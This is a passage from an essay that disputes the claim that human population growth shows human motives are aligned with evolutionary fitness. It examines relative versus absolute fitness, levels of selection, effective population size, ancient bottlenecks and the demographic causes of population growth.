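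The commenter is right that relative frequency doesn't capture what people mean by success, since nobody would call such a species successful. But the argument from human numbers uses success as evidence of what selection built, so it depends on what selection tends to produce. The mosquito experiments show that selection can produce the outcome the commenter thought absurd.

Relative fitness also has nothing to say about whether a whole species is doing well. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* gives the short proof. If type i makes up a share q<sub>i</sub> of one generation and q<sub>i</sub>′ of the next, its relative fitness is q<sub>i</sub>′ / q<sub>i</sub>. The average over the population is

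Σ q<sub>i</sub> (q<sub>i</sub>′ / q<sub>i</sub>) = Σ q<sub>i</sub>′ = 1

because shares always add up to one. The average is 1 for eight billion humans, for the last few hundred of a dying species and for the bacteria in a collapsing culture. When a species dies out, there is no next generation to have a share of, and the measure is undefined.

Relative fitness therefore can't show that humans are a failure, as Cannell says, or that they are a success. The claim that they have done well needs an absolute measure. Population size is a fair one, because it is the starting population multiplied by the average absolute fitness of every generation since. But growth is much less dramatic per generation. If a species became ten thousand times as numerous over 10,000 generations at a steady rate, its members left an average of only 1.0009 surviving offspring each. Gene A's carriers had an advantage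 over their rivals more than fifty times as large as that 0.0009 gain, yet their population shrank.

Some of Cannell's critics make the opposite mistake. One wrote that humans "very very obviously fail to maximize the relative frequency of their genes", given the opportunities they have. That is true of a person who could raise four children but chooses to raise one while the neighbours raise three, but it can't be true of everyone at once. If every couple in the world had half as many children, the population would fall, but nobody's relative fitness would change. By this measure, neither a general fall in birth rates nor general population growth shows whether human motives serve genetic fitness.

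Testing whether a motive increases relative fitness requires comparing how many descendants people with and without it leave in the same population. A motive could increase relative fitness even if the population is shrinking, or fail to increase it even if the population is growing.

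## Whether fitness belongs to genes, individuals, populations or species

Relative fitness compares an allele or a person with rivals in the same population. Cannell instead compares species, and credits humans as a whole with every gene copy that any human carries. In a footnote to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell tells readers to be wary of any definition of peak fitness that doesn't put the currently triumphant species on top. That advice selects a definition by the result it produces, so it gives no independent reason to measure fitness at the species level.

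Lewontin pointed out that natural selection can act on molecules, cells, organisms, populations or species, as long as they vary, reproduce and pass on their differences. Biologists have long disputed which of these it does act on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the dispute mixes up four separate questions: what gets copied, what survives or fails as a unit, what benefits in the long run and what ends up with the adaptations. These questions can have different answers. For example, a hawk's genes get copied, but the whole bird survives or fails as a unit and has adaptations such as sharp eyes for catching mice.

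### Alleles

George Williams made the case for the gene in 1966, using Socrates as an example. When Socrates died, his body and his combination of genes disappeared. Any child of his inherited only a shuffled half of that combination, though single genes of his may still exist. Richard Dawkins, whose book *The Selfish Gene* made this view famous, quotes the passage in *Foxes in the Show* and agrees with Williams that the unit of selection is normally the gene. Something must last for thousands of generations for selection to make it more common over that time, and a person's full set of genes lasts for only one lifetime.

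At the level of genes, "humans succeeded" has no single meaning, because whenever one allele replaced another in human ancestors, one human allele spread and another disappeared. An allele that spread until everyone inherited it from both parents now has about 16 billion copies, two per person. But population growth multiplies harmful alleles too. If an allele for an inherited disease has kept the same share of the gene pool since 1850, it now has nearly seven times as many copies as it did then.

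Gene drives spread even though they harm their carriers. Lewontin describes a natural one, the *t* allele of the house mouse, which is carried by about 85% of the effective sperm of males with one copy. Some versions make males with two copies sterile. Mice often live in small groups in which one or two males do most of the breeding, so a group can end up with only sterile males and die out. Selection among sperm therefore makes the allele more common, while selection among mice and among groups makes it rarer.

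### Traits and molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from January 2026, rejects counting DNA molecules as a measure of fitness. An animal could pack several spare copies of its genome into every cell using few extra resources, but animals generally don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. This would be very strange if selection favoured making as much DNA as possible. The post explains that selection acts on genes in Gregor Mendel's sense, as units of heredity that make offspring resemble their parents, so an animal that leaves no offspring has failed by this measure, however much spare DNA it carries.

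The post uses this to dispute the claim that people care about love, family and perhaps passing on some of their traits, but not about their genes. If selection acts on traits, passing on traits is the same as passing on genes. Most people want there to be many future people who resemble them in body and behaviour, so on this view they do want their genes to spread, and humans are "somewhat" aligned with evolution.

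The biology is mostly right, though the post mentions viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome as partial exceptions. The conclusion about motives is weaker. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replied that people evolved many rules of thumb that more or less reproduced their traits in the ancestral environment, but they don't value that reproduction for its own sake and care about many other things. Another commenter observed that people have babies at a rate far above chance and far below the optimum, and thought that calling this "aligned" or "misaligned" was a matter of interpretation.

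Most of what makes future people similar to oneself, such as hands, language and a sense of humour, depends on alleles that nearly everyone shares, so strangers' children can completely satisfy a wish for such people to exist. But selection depends on the differences between people, and biologists measure Hamilton's relatedness against the population average, so an average stranger counts as zero. If someone without children wants humanity to continue, fulfilling that wish is good for the species but does not increase the share of that person's own alleles. The post's argument therefore works only if one already assumes that fitness should be measured for the species.

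The post's defence, in a footnote, is that people who ask whether "humans" are aligned have already agreed to treat the species as a whole, and that scoring individuals would give the same answer because living humans are so alike. Humans are alike in their basic design, but they differ a great deal in how many children they have. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre reports feeling revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre, which would be the greatest possible success for one person's alleles, and expects that others would feel the same.

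### Individuals

Lewontin calls the individual the primary focus of evolution by natural selection. Individual people cannot all succeed in relative terms, since their average relative fitness is always 1. Cannell accepts that many individuals fail, and estimates in the dialogue that over half of women and perhaps under half of men reproduce. Cannell therefore considers the statement that humans don't pursue fitness "true but uninteresting" when it refers to individuals, and judges fitness by the species instead.

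Cannell goes further and says that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly all its members are almost completely misaligned, because a large population averages out their differences. This is true only of errors that differ from person to person. Suppose that person i's motives lead to s + e<sub>i</sub> fewer children than the number that would be best for that person's fitness, where s is the same for everyone and e<sub>i</sub> is a personal quirk that averages zero. Across N people the average shortfall is

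s + (e<sub>1</sub> + … + e<sub>N</sub>) / N

If the quirks are independent, the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and becomes negligible among eight billion people, but the shared error s stays the same size. People inherited much the same appetites and increasingly live among the same inventions, so if their motives have diverged from fitness, much of the error is probably shared. For example, most people like having sex without a pregnancy each time, and no equally large group has the opposite preference to cancel this out.

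TekhneMakre asked whether people who left no children could obviously have had some by trying. Cannell answered that the reason for a failure is irrelevant to evolution, since an early death and a choice not to reproduce are just failures of different organs. This is correct as a description of selection, because both leave no offspring. But the reason matters to the argument from human numbers, which is about motives. Unlike a child's death from malaria, an adult's choice to remain childless might be evidence about whether human desires still serve fitness.

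### Populations

A population can be a unit of selection if some populations survive or spread more than others because of how their members differ. George Price found an equation that separates this from selection inside each population. Suppose that the groups start out equal in size. Let p be an allele's share of one group, Δp the change in that share over a generation, and w the group's growth relative to the average group. As *The Price Equation Program* gives it, the change in the allele's overall share is

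Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive when groups with more of the allele grow faster. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* formally defines group selection as a covariance of this kind. The other term is the average change within groups, weighted toward fast-growing groups.

For example, two groups might each contain 100 asexual individuals, some of whom carry an allele that makes them help everyone in their group. Non-helpers leave 1 + p offspring each, where p is the share of helpers in the group. Helping reduces the helper's own offspring by 0.1, so helpers leave 0.9 + p each.

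| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring of helpers | 136 | 22 | 158 |
| Offspring of non-helpers | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| Helpers in the next generation | 79.1% | 18.6% | 54.5% |

Helpers' share falls within both groups but rises in the total population, because the group with more helpers grows much faster. The covariance adds 5.6 percentage points to their overall share, and selection within groups subtracts 1.1. If each group had started with 50 helpers, the groups would have grown equally, the covariance would have been zero, and the helpers' overall share would have fallen to 48.3%. The total population rises from 200 to 290 in both cases, so its size doesn't show whether helping is spreading.

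Even when the groups differ, the helpers' gain is temporary if the groups stay apart, because non-helpers keep gaining within each group. For the helpers' gain to last, new groups that differ from one another have to keep forming. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* tested an extreme case, in which cooperators destroy themselves for the benefit of others. When every group started with the same mixture, the Price equation predicted that the cooperators' share would fall. They could persist when groups started with an average of about 1.5 individuals or fewer, because most groups then contained only one type.

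Lewontin likewise expected selection between populations to work best when a few individuals start each new population and populations last only about as long as their members. One of his examples is the myxoma virus, which Australians introduced to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of infected rabbits, but later strains were milder, even in laboratory rabbits that had evolved no resistance. Each infected rabbit contains a separate population of viruses, and mosquitoes carry a few of them to the next rabbit. Mosquitoes don't bite dead rabbits, so viruses that killed quickly had less time to spread.

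Ancestral human groups probably met these conditions much less often. A new band would usually have had more than one or two founders, and marriage between bands mixed their alleles. Selection between human groups may still have mattered, but it would have been weak unless the groups were genetically very different.

The equation also doesn't identify causes by itself. *Beyond formal equivalence* notes that selection among individuals can produce part of the difference between groups. If an allele protects only its carriers from malaria, a group with many carriers will grow faster, and the covariance will be positive even though nobody's survival depends on the group. *Price's equation made clear* adds that kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing the same process. In the example above, helpers mostly help other helpers, much as animals that help relatives tend to help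 carriers of their own alleles.

For a population, success would mean making up a growing share of humanity. Europe's population has nearly doubled since 1900, but its share of the world's people has fallen from about a quarter to about 9%. Europeans therefore did badly by this measure despite their growth in numbers, which can't be seen from the global total of eight billion.

### Lineages and General Evolution

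In the October 2023 dialogue, TekhneMakre distinguished two processes called evolution. "General Evolution" is the tendency of anything that copies itself, such as a gene, an organism or an idea, to become common. A "Lineage Evolution" is the history of selection along one line of descent, from the first living thing to a species alive today. TekhneMakre took Cannell to be judging humanity by General Evolution, under which a species of eight billion does well. But TekhneMakre argued that nearly all of the design of humans came from selection within the human lineage, which promoted genes that became more common among the members of each ancestral species.

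The history of the human lineage supports TekhneMakre on this point. It split from the chimpanzee lineage roughly seven million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that allows about 280,000 generations of selection among individuals. Palaeontologists have named only about twenty species on the human side of the split, so selection among those species had very few chances to act. Lewontin explains that selection among populations and species works more slowly because they usually last for many individual lifetimes.

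A lineage isn't normally a unit of selection either. The philosopher David Hull called lineages "evolvers", meaning things that change because of selection on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has directly claimed evolvers are units of selection.

Cannell replied that the source of the pressure doesn't matter, because a large corporation still optimises for profit even though most of its innovation comes from competition inside it. The comparison leaves out the managers, who can promote employees whose work makes money and dismiss those whose rivalry harms the firm. No one does this for a species, which is why an allele like gene A can spread while the population shrinks.

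TekhneMakre came to doubt that evolution of any kind has a utility function, a ranking of possible futures from better to worse. TekhneMakre compared evolution to a program that searches for faster chip designs. Such a program produces excellent chips but has no preferences about the rest of the world. On this view, humans can't be misaligned with evolution the way one agent can be misaligned with another, so TekhneMakre stopped describing them that way. TekhneMakre still held that strong selection for one thing had produced creatures that plan for something else, and called this "selection-misalignment".

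Cannell answered that evolution clearly moves in some direction. Computer scientists write evolutionary algorithms with explicit fitness functions, and the DNA of living things is far more compressible than random sequences, which Cannell attributes to selection for fitness. But a process can have a direction at every step without raising any overall score. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and males of each colour have a different mating strategy. Orange males outcompete blue, yellow outcompete orange, and blue outcompete yellow, so the most common colour changes in a cycle. No score for the whole population could rise at every step, because the cycle returns to where it began.

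This weakens Cannell's formula, which depends on a function E that scores the state of the world for human genetic fitness. If evolution has no such function, then people are choosing the measure when they define E as the number of human gene copies, and the very large result doesn't show that humans meet a standard set by evolution.

### Species

Selection happens among species. The palaeontologist David Jablonski studied fossil snails and clams from the late Cretaceous and found that species with wide geographic ranges lasted longer than species with narrow ones. Closely related species also tended to have ranges of similar size, so range size was partly heritable at the species level. Humans live on every continent, which probably makes them harder to wipe out than the other apes.

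But fitness at this level depends on whether a group survives and reproduces, not on how many individuals it contains. Lewontin says a population survives if it hasn't gone extinct, "regardless of the numbers of individuals it contains", and reproduces by founding new colonies with the same properties. A species reproduces by giving rise to new species. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, similarly distinguishes between measuring a group's fitness by the individuals it produces and by the new groups it produces. Cannell's score adds up the success of individual humans, but only a count of new groups would treat the species itself as something that reproduces.

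Humans do poorly by that measure. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has no living daughter species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.5 million years with a far smaller population. Since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, the human lineage has left one living species and the chimpanzee lineage has left two, chimpanzees and bonobos. These counts are too small to prove much, but they don't put humans four orders of magnitude ahead.

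A species can also thrive without any adaptation for doing so. Lewontin's examples include pests, weeds, rats and mice that were once rare and happened to suit the habitats people made. Human motives might have suited farming and city life by a similar accident.

### The Neanderthals

The fitness of the Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago, depends heavily on the unit chosen. Modern humans spreading out of Africa replaced them but also had children with them. People with mostly non-African ancestry now get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

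If Neanderthals and modern humans were separate species, modern humans survived and Neanderthals went extinct. But they could produce fertile children together, and some biologists place them in a single species. In that case no species died out, and one population swamped another, which Lewontin counts as a form of selection between populations. Whether the same events count as an extinction or a merger therefore depends on how biologists classify the two groups.

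Modern human populations clearly left more descendants than Neanderthal populations, but this doesn't show that selection acted on populations as units, because individual modern humans may simply have raised more children. Long-term reproductive success was more mixed among individuals. Several early groups of modern humans in Europe and Siberia left no detectable descendants among people alive today, while a few Neanderthals who had children with modern humans are now ancestors of billions.

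Neanderthal alleles also had very different fates from one another. No living person is known to carry Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, and long stretches of the chromosomes contain no Neanderthal DNA in anyone. Some Neanderthal alleles have become common, and about half of the people in South Asia carry a set that raises the risk of severe COVID-19. At many other places in the genome, the Neanderthal and modern human versions were identical, so neither could replace the other.

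Neanderthal DNA makes up two per cent of the DNA of roughly 6.5 billion people, which amounts to about 130 million complete Neanderthal genomes. If 100,000 Neanderthals were alive at once, which is a generous estimate, their DNA is now more than a thousand times as abundant as it was then. Measured by total copies, the Neanderthals were a great success, even though they are extinct and their share of the gene pool is small.

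Neanderthals presumably ate, mated and looked after their children for much the same reasons as the *Homo sapiens* who replaced them. Neither the extinction of one species nor the survival of the other is therefore good evidence of whether those motives worked.

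## Why eight billion people carry the genetic diversity of a small population

The ancestors of living people were few until recently, and human DNA still shows it. Two copies of the human genome differ at only about one letter in 1,000, which is very little for a species of eight billion. Geneticists use such differences to estimate an effective population size, and for humans they usually get between 10,000 and 20,000. This figure matters to the argument from population growth because it roughly indicates how many people were alive while natural selection was shaping human motives.

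### From DNA differences to population size

The census population size is the number of individuals alive. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* describes effective population size as a theoretical construct that lets researchers compare real populations with a simple ideal one. In the usual ideal, the Wright-Fisher model, N individuals mate at random and a new generation of N replaces them all at once. Each gene copy in the new generation comes from a copy picked at random in the old one.

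Some copies of a gene are passed on several times and others not at all, so an allele's share of the gene pool changes by chance even if the allele has no effect on anyone. This random change is called genetic drift. A population of N individuals has 2N copies of each gene, and drift removes a fraction 1/(2N) of the population's genetic variation every generation. That is 5% in a population of ten and 0.005% in a population of 10,000. The effective size of a real population is the size of the idealized population that would drift at the same rate.

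Mutation replaces the variation that drift removes, and the balance between them gives a formula. Take two copies of the same stretch of DNA and trace them back in time. In each generation there is a 1/(2N) chance that both came from a single parental copy, so on average their common ancestor lived 2N generations ago. Both lines of descent have been collecting mutations since then, at a rate of μ per letter per generation. The expected number of differences per letter is therefore

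π = 2 × 2N<sub>e</sub> × μ = 4N<sub>e</sub>μ

where N<sub>e</sub> is the effective size. *Regionally enriched rare deleterious exonic variants in the UK and Ireland* relies on this formula to compare regional populations, and finds unusually low diversity in Shetland and Orkney, whose people were long isolated.

For humans, π is about 0.001 and μ is about 1.25 per 100 million, so N<sub>e</sub> is 0.001 / (4 × 0.0000000125), or 20,000. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) uses a diversity of 0.0008, close to the average across 26 populations, which gives 16,000. Many older studies assumed a mutation rate twice as high and got about 10,000.

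If the effective size were eight billion, the formula would give 400 differences per letter, which is impossible because two letters either match or don't. Mutation would instead scramble all the DNA that selection didn't protect, until two people's letters matched there only by chance, but this would take more than a billion years. The seven generations since 1850 have added fewer than two differences per ten million letters, so we can infer almost nothing about today's population size from today's genetic diversity.

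### Why a large recent population barely counts

When a population changes in size, its effective size over t generations is roughly the harmonic mean of the sizes:

N<sub>e</sub> = t / (1/N<sub>1</sub> + 1/N<sub>2</sub> + … + 1/N<sub>t</sub>)

Small generations dominate this average because they lose the most variation. Suppose a population spends nine generations at 10,000 and one at eight billion. Its ordinary average is about 800 million, but its effective size is

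10 / (9/10,000 + 1/8,000,000,000) ≈ 11,100

Even with nine generations at eight billion and only one at 10,000, the effective size would be just 100,000.

The real human proportions are far more lopsided. With an effective size of 20,000, two gene copies typically had their common ancestor about 40,000 generations, or a million years, ago. Only about 400 of those generations came after farming began. Even if the population had been infinitely large for all 400, the effective size would rise only from 20,000 to about 20,200. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* likewise treats the recent expansion as too late to affect its estimate of an effective size of 10,000 for most of the last million years.

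A population with an effective size of 20,000 can contain more than 20,000 people, because children and the old don't breed and some adults leave many more offspring than others. If 1,000 men fathered all the children of 9,000 women, the effective size would be 4 × 1,000 × 9,000 / 10,000, or 3,600, although 10,000 adults were breeding. The ancestral population could easily have been several times its effective size, but not the hundreds of thousands of times needed to match today's population.

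### Rarer apes with more diversity

Several of the other great apes are more genetically diverse than humans, though humans outnumber each of them by at least ten thousand to one. Geneticists often measure diversity within a single animal by counting the DNA letters that differ between the genome copies from its two parents. In western lowland gorillas, 1.4 to 2.0 letters per 1,000 differ, according to *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics*, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 in humans. Central chimpanzees, Bornean orangutans and Sumatran orangutans are also far more diverse than humans.

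Bonobos and western chimpanzees, however, are about as genetically uniform as people outside Africa, and eastern gorillas have only 0.55 to 0.80 differences per 1,000 DNA letters. *A curated dataset of great ape genome diversity* (Han, Riyahi and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 332 ape genomes, found the same pattern as earlier studies.

If Sumatran orangutans mutate at the same rate as humans, their genetic diversity implies an effective population size of more than 30,000, although fewer than 15,000 are alive. Their recent population collapse has barely reduced their effective size, just as recent population growth has barely increased that of humans.

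Population size affects genetic diversity if it is sustained for long enough. James and Eyre-Walker (2020), in *Mitochondrial DNA Sequence Diversity in Mammals*, compared 639 species and found that diversity correlated with the size of a species' geographic range, which they used as a proxy for abundance. Humans now live almost everywhere on land, but they spread too recently to have built up the diversity that usually comes with such a large range.

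The human lineage has lost diversity since it separated from that of chimpanzees and bonobos. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effective size of the shared ancestral population at about 198,000, roughly ten times the human figure. *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* gives bonobos a long-term effective size of 11,900 to 23,800, so humans and bonobos are about equal by this measure, without Cannell's gap of four orders of magnitude.

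Still, effective size is no better than census size as a measure of fitness. It reflects the rate of genetic drift in a population, and a species with little variation can be doing very well. The gap Cannell measures is too new to have left much trace in human diversity.

### What growth did to the genome

Recent growth left one clear mark on human DNA, a large excess of rare variants. In a population of constant size, the number of variants that appear i times in a sample is proportional to 1/i, so half as many appear twice as appear once. When a population grows quickly, more births produce more new mutations each generation, and most of these have not had time to spread beyond a few relatives.

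In 2012 Jacob Tennessen and colleagues sequenced protein-coding genes in 2,440 people and found that 86% of the variants had a frequency below 0.5%. The constant-size rule predicts about 42% for a sample that large. Growth doesn't explain all of the excess, because selection also keeps harmful variants rare. Alon Keinan and Andrew Clark showed in the same year that earlier estimates of the excess had disagreed mainly because of sample size, since a variant carried by one person in 5,000 will rarely turn up in a sample of fifty.

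Gao and Keinan (2014), in *High burden of private mutations due to explosive human population growth*, tested for growth more directly by asking what proportion of the variants in a newly sequenced person would be absent from a large existing sample. Models without recent growth predicted too few, and models with it fitted much better. Selection against harmful variants can't fully explain this result, because the data included stretches of DNA chosen to be free of selection. Kim and Schuster's *Poor Man's 1000 Genome Project* (2013) also supports growth. The model that best fitted its 7,098 genomes of maternally inherited DNA had severe bottlenecks followed by exponential growth outside Africa.

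Growth has also increased the supply of mutations. Each newborn carries about 75 new ones, and far more babies are now born. In a population of eight billion, any given letter of the genome mutates about 200 times per generation, whereas in a population of 20,000 it would mutate about once in 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. Almost every one-letter change that a person can survive probably exists in someone alive today.

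Many of these changes are harmful. *Whole-Exome Sequencing Reveals a Rapid Change in the Frequency* compared French Canadians, whose founders arrived fewer than 20 generations ago, with people in France. The French Canadians had more rare variants, and a larger share of those variants were of kinds likely to damage a protein. However, individuals in the two groups carried about the same total number of new alleles. The small number of founders probably explains part of the difference in rare variants, because drift can make a harmful allele common before selection removes it.

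Drift is much weaker in a large population. Selection usually outweighs it when an allele's advantage is greater than about 1/(2N<sub>e</sub>), which is one in 40,000 for an effective size of 20,000 and one in 16 billion for an effective size of eight billion. Selection can therefore act on much smaller differences in a larger population, but it doesn't act any faster. An allele with a 1% advantage that had a frequency of 1% when farming began would have reached about 35% by now. If it had been at 1% in 1850, it would now be at 1.07%.

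Four hundred generations is long enough for some evolutionary change. In several herding populations, alleles that let adults digest milk became common within that time. Traits that depend on many genes can also shift faster than any one of their alleles, because small changes across those genes add up. But hunger, sexual desire and attachment to offspring are much older than farming, and other mammals have them too.

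### The disputed crash 930,000 years ago

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, proposed that human ancestors once nearly died out. Using the genomes of 3,154 living people, they inferred a population of only about 1,280 breeding individuals from roughly 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. At 24 years per generation, the bottleneck would have lasted almost 4,900 generations, and genetic drift would have removed about 85% of the original variation.

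Hu and colleagues' program, FitCoal, calculates how many genetic variants should appear once, twice, three times and so on under each possible history of population sizes, then finds the history that best matches the real counts. They also pointed to a gap in the African and Eurasian fossil record around the right time.

But very different population histories can produce almost the same counts. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) found a history with no sudden changes and only a mild decline that matched the counts expected from the proposed crash. They simulated genomes from this mild history, and two other programs, Relate and MSMC2, roughly recovered it from those genomes. FitCoal inferred a sharp crash that was not in the history, even when given the exact expected counts, free of sampling noise.

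They also found it odd that the signal appeared in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so everyone should have inherited the effects of a crash 900,000 years ago. Later population declines may have hidden the signal outside Africa. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* estimates that effective population size fell to 9% of its earlier peak in Europeans and 8% in Asians, compared with 31% in the Yoruba of West Africa and 74% in the Khoisan of southern Africa. But these declines wouldn't explain why FitCoal detected a crash in data simulated without one.

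Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that the model with the crash fitted human data worse than a model without it. In both models, all human ancestors belong to one randomly mating population. Cousins, Scally and Durbin dropped that assumption, because a population that splits and later rejoins can look like a single population that changed in size. In their best model, two ancestral populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, contributing roughly 80% and 20% of the ancestry of living people. The larger contributor went through a severe bottleneck just after the split, and they couldn't get an equally good fit without one. So there may well have been a bottleneck, but in only one population and hundreds of thousands of years earlier than the proposed crash.

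Fossils offer little support for a population crash 930,000 years ago. In comments quoted by Popular Archaeology, Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer reason that humans were probably widespread at the time, so any crash was either short or had limited effects on other human lineages. The population geneticist Aaron Ragsdale, in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*, adds that the total population is often much larger than the number of breeders estimated by genetic methods like this one.

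The critics have the better argument about the crash, but they don't propose a large population instead. Human ancestors were scarce for a very long time, whether or not they came close to extinction. In the model with two ancestral populations, the smaller contributor had an effective size of about 39,200.

### Abundance came after the motives

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 12,000 generations, and farming began only in the last 3% of them. The motives that people share with other mammals are older still. Humans stayed scarce while selection was shaping and maintaining their motives, so those motives can't have spread by producing a large population like today's eight billion.

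The human population, like that of white-tailed deer, has changed greatly in size while basic drives have stayed much the same. By Cannell's method, humans 100,000 years ago would have scored close to 1.

A defender of the argument can use this history as support. If selection has had little time to adapt people to farms and cities, then their old motives had to work there largely unchanged. If those motives had depended on the details of life in small foraging bands, they should have failed, and the population should have shrunk. Instead it grew enormously, as one would expect if the motives were robust proxies for fitness. On this reading, the recent record is more informative than the long period of scarcity because it tests the motives in conditions that didn't shape them.

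This is a good reason not to dismiss the recent growth. But if motives are robust, we should expect only that people will keep reproducing when conditions change, not that their numbers will rise to eight billion. The population could also have grown that much with less robust motives. Suppose that new conditions doubled the share of children who survived in a stable population, while people's motives led them to have a third fewer children. The population would still grow by a third every generation. Whether anything like this happened depends on how much of the growth came from births and how much from falling death rates.

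Better evidence that evolved motivations are robust comes from before farming, when the total population was still small. Foragers with the same basic drives settled Australian deserts, Siberian tundra and American forests, and raised enough children to sustain a population in each. But in all of those places, sex regularly led to pregnancy. Reliable contraception has weakened that link only in the last two or three generations.

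## Whether growth came from more births or fewer deaths

Falling death rates account for most of the growth in human numbers since 1800. The world then had about a billion people, and Lee (2003), in *The Demographic Transition*, estimates that women had about six children each. By 2024 there were 8.2 billion people, and women had 2.3 children each, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). The argument from human numbers depends on evolved motivations having produced this growth, but the motives that lead people to have children are mostly different from those that lead them to build sewers, which lower death rates.

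### Daughters per woman

Demographers combine births and deaths in the net reproduction rate, which is the number of daughters an average newborn girl would go on to have at current birth and death rates. A rate of 1 means that each generation of women exactly replaces itself. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, write it as

NRR = Σ b<sub>x</sub> l<sub>x</sub>

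Here l<sub>x</sub> is the share of girls who survive to age x, b<sub>x</sub> is the rate at which women of that age give birth to daughters, and the sum runs over all ages. If the rates stay the same for long enough, the population grows at a yearly rate of ln(NRR) / G, where G is the average age of parents when their children are born.

Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, gives an approximation that needs only three numbers. One is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at the birth rates of a given year. The others are the share of babies who are girls and the share of girls who survive to the average age of motherhood. The product of all three is roughly the net reproduction rate. If 48.8% of babies are girls, it works out like this:

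| Children per woman | Girls who survive to bear children | Net reproduction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 2.2 | 95% | 1.02 |

If the average age at childbearing is 29, the first and last populations grow by less than 0.1% a year and the middle one by about 2.7%. Women in the middle population have no more children than women in the first. A population that goes through all three stages keeps the people it gained in the middle stage, so it can end up many times larger even though its last generation replaces itself no better than its first.

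Doubling either births or survival doubles the net reproduction rate, and Henneberg and Rühli point out that a population shrinks just the same whether deaths rise or births fall. Growth from fewer deaths is therefore a real gain in absolute fitness. Whether growth came from more births or fewer deaths still matters because it helps to show which motives, if any, were responsible.

### Foragers

Hunter-gatherers of the twentieth century multiplied much faster than early humans could have. Gurven and Davison (2019) found in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history* that these populations grew by 1.1% a year on average, or about 1.4 daughters per woman. At 1% a year, a hundred people would become 7.5 billion in less than 2,000 years. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so their average growth must have been very close to zero.

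The !Kung of southern Africa had near-zero population growth in normal conditions. According to *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis*, mothers there have about four children, about half of whom survive and reproduce. Most of the other groups had too many surviving children for zero growth. To stop growing through lower fertility alone, most would have needed fewer than four births per woman, which is rare without contraception. Higher mortality alone would have stopped growth in the fastest-growing groups only if life expectancy had been below 20 years, lower than any on record for a human population.

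Gurven and Davison think the most likely explanation is somewhat worse conditions in ordinary years combined with occasional disasters. Population growth would average zero if the average hunter-gatherer woman had one fewer child, death rates were 20% higher, and in one year out of every 50, child deaths doubled and adult deaths rose tenfold.

Tax records of the Sámi, who hunted, fished and gathered in northern Scandinavia, show growth and collapse of this kind. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) calculate that Sámi populations grew by 1 to 3% a year in good periods during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. In one part of northern Finland, the number of taxpayers rose quickly and then crashed between 1645 and 1655, while communities complained of hunger and a lack of game. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue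 that the long-run average size of a foraging population depends on how much food its environment produces.

This record is good evidence that human motives reliably lead to surviving children when there is room for more people. It is also evidence that a population's long-run size depends on something other than those motives, because the population grew in one decade and starved in the next while people's motives stayed the same.

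Even before farming, foragers' advantage over chimpanzees in population growth came mainly from better survival rather than more births. Gurven and Davison found that a female chimpanzee who lives through her reproductive years has 7.3 births on average, compared with 6.0 for women in the ten small-scale societies they studied. But human adults are more likely to survive, which Gurven and Davison connect with food sharing between generations, cooperation and accumulated knowledge.

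### Farming and the limits of food

Farming seems to have raised both births and deaths. *When the world's population took off* estimates that women had about two more children each after their communities began farming. The evidence is a jump in the proportion of young skeletons in cemeteries. A population with many births has many young people, so more of its dead are young, even if the risk of dying at each age stays the same.

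*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared 101 European cemeteries from before and after farming arrived. Among skeletons aged five or older, the typical proportion aged 5 to 19 rose from 16% to 27%. The growth lasted about 720 years. The number of radiocarbon dates from settlements, a rough guide to population, also rose after farming arrived but fell sharply within a few centuries.

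One explanation is that cereals and settled life allowed women to have babies closer together. *Demography of grandmothering* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, many of whom still forage, settled mothers have 7.7 children and mobile mothers have 6.6. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory in which early farming populations grew by 1 to 2% a year until deaths caught up with births. New diseases, sewage near homes, shorter breastfeeding and a poorer diet killed many of the extra children.

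Over thousands of years, early farming populations grew no faster than foraging populations. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* finds a long-term growth rate of 0.04% a year for both. Gurven and Davison cite estimates that the world population rose from 4 million to 425 million between 7,000 and 500 years ago, a hundredfold increase but only 0.072% a year. Either rate requires no more than 1.02 daughters per woman.

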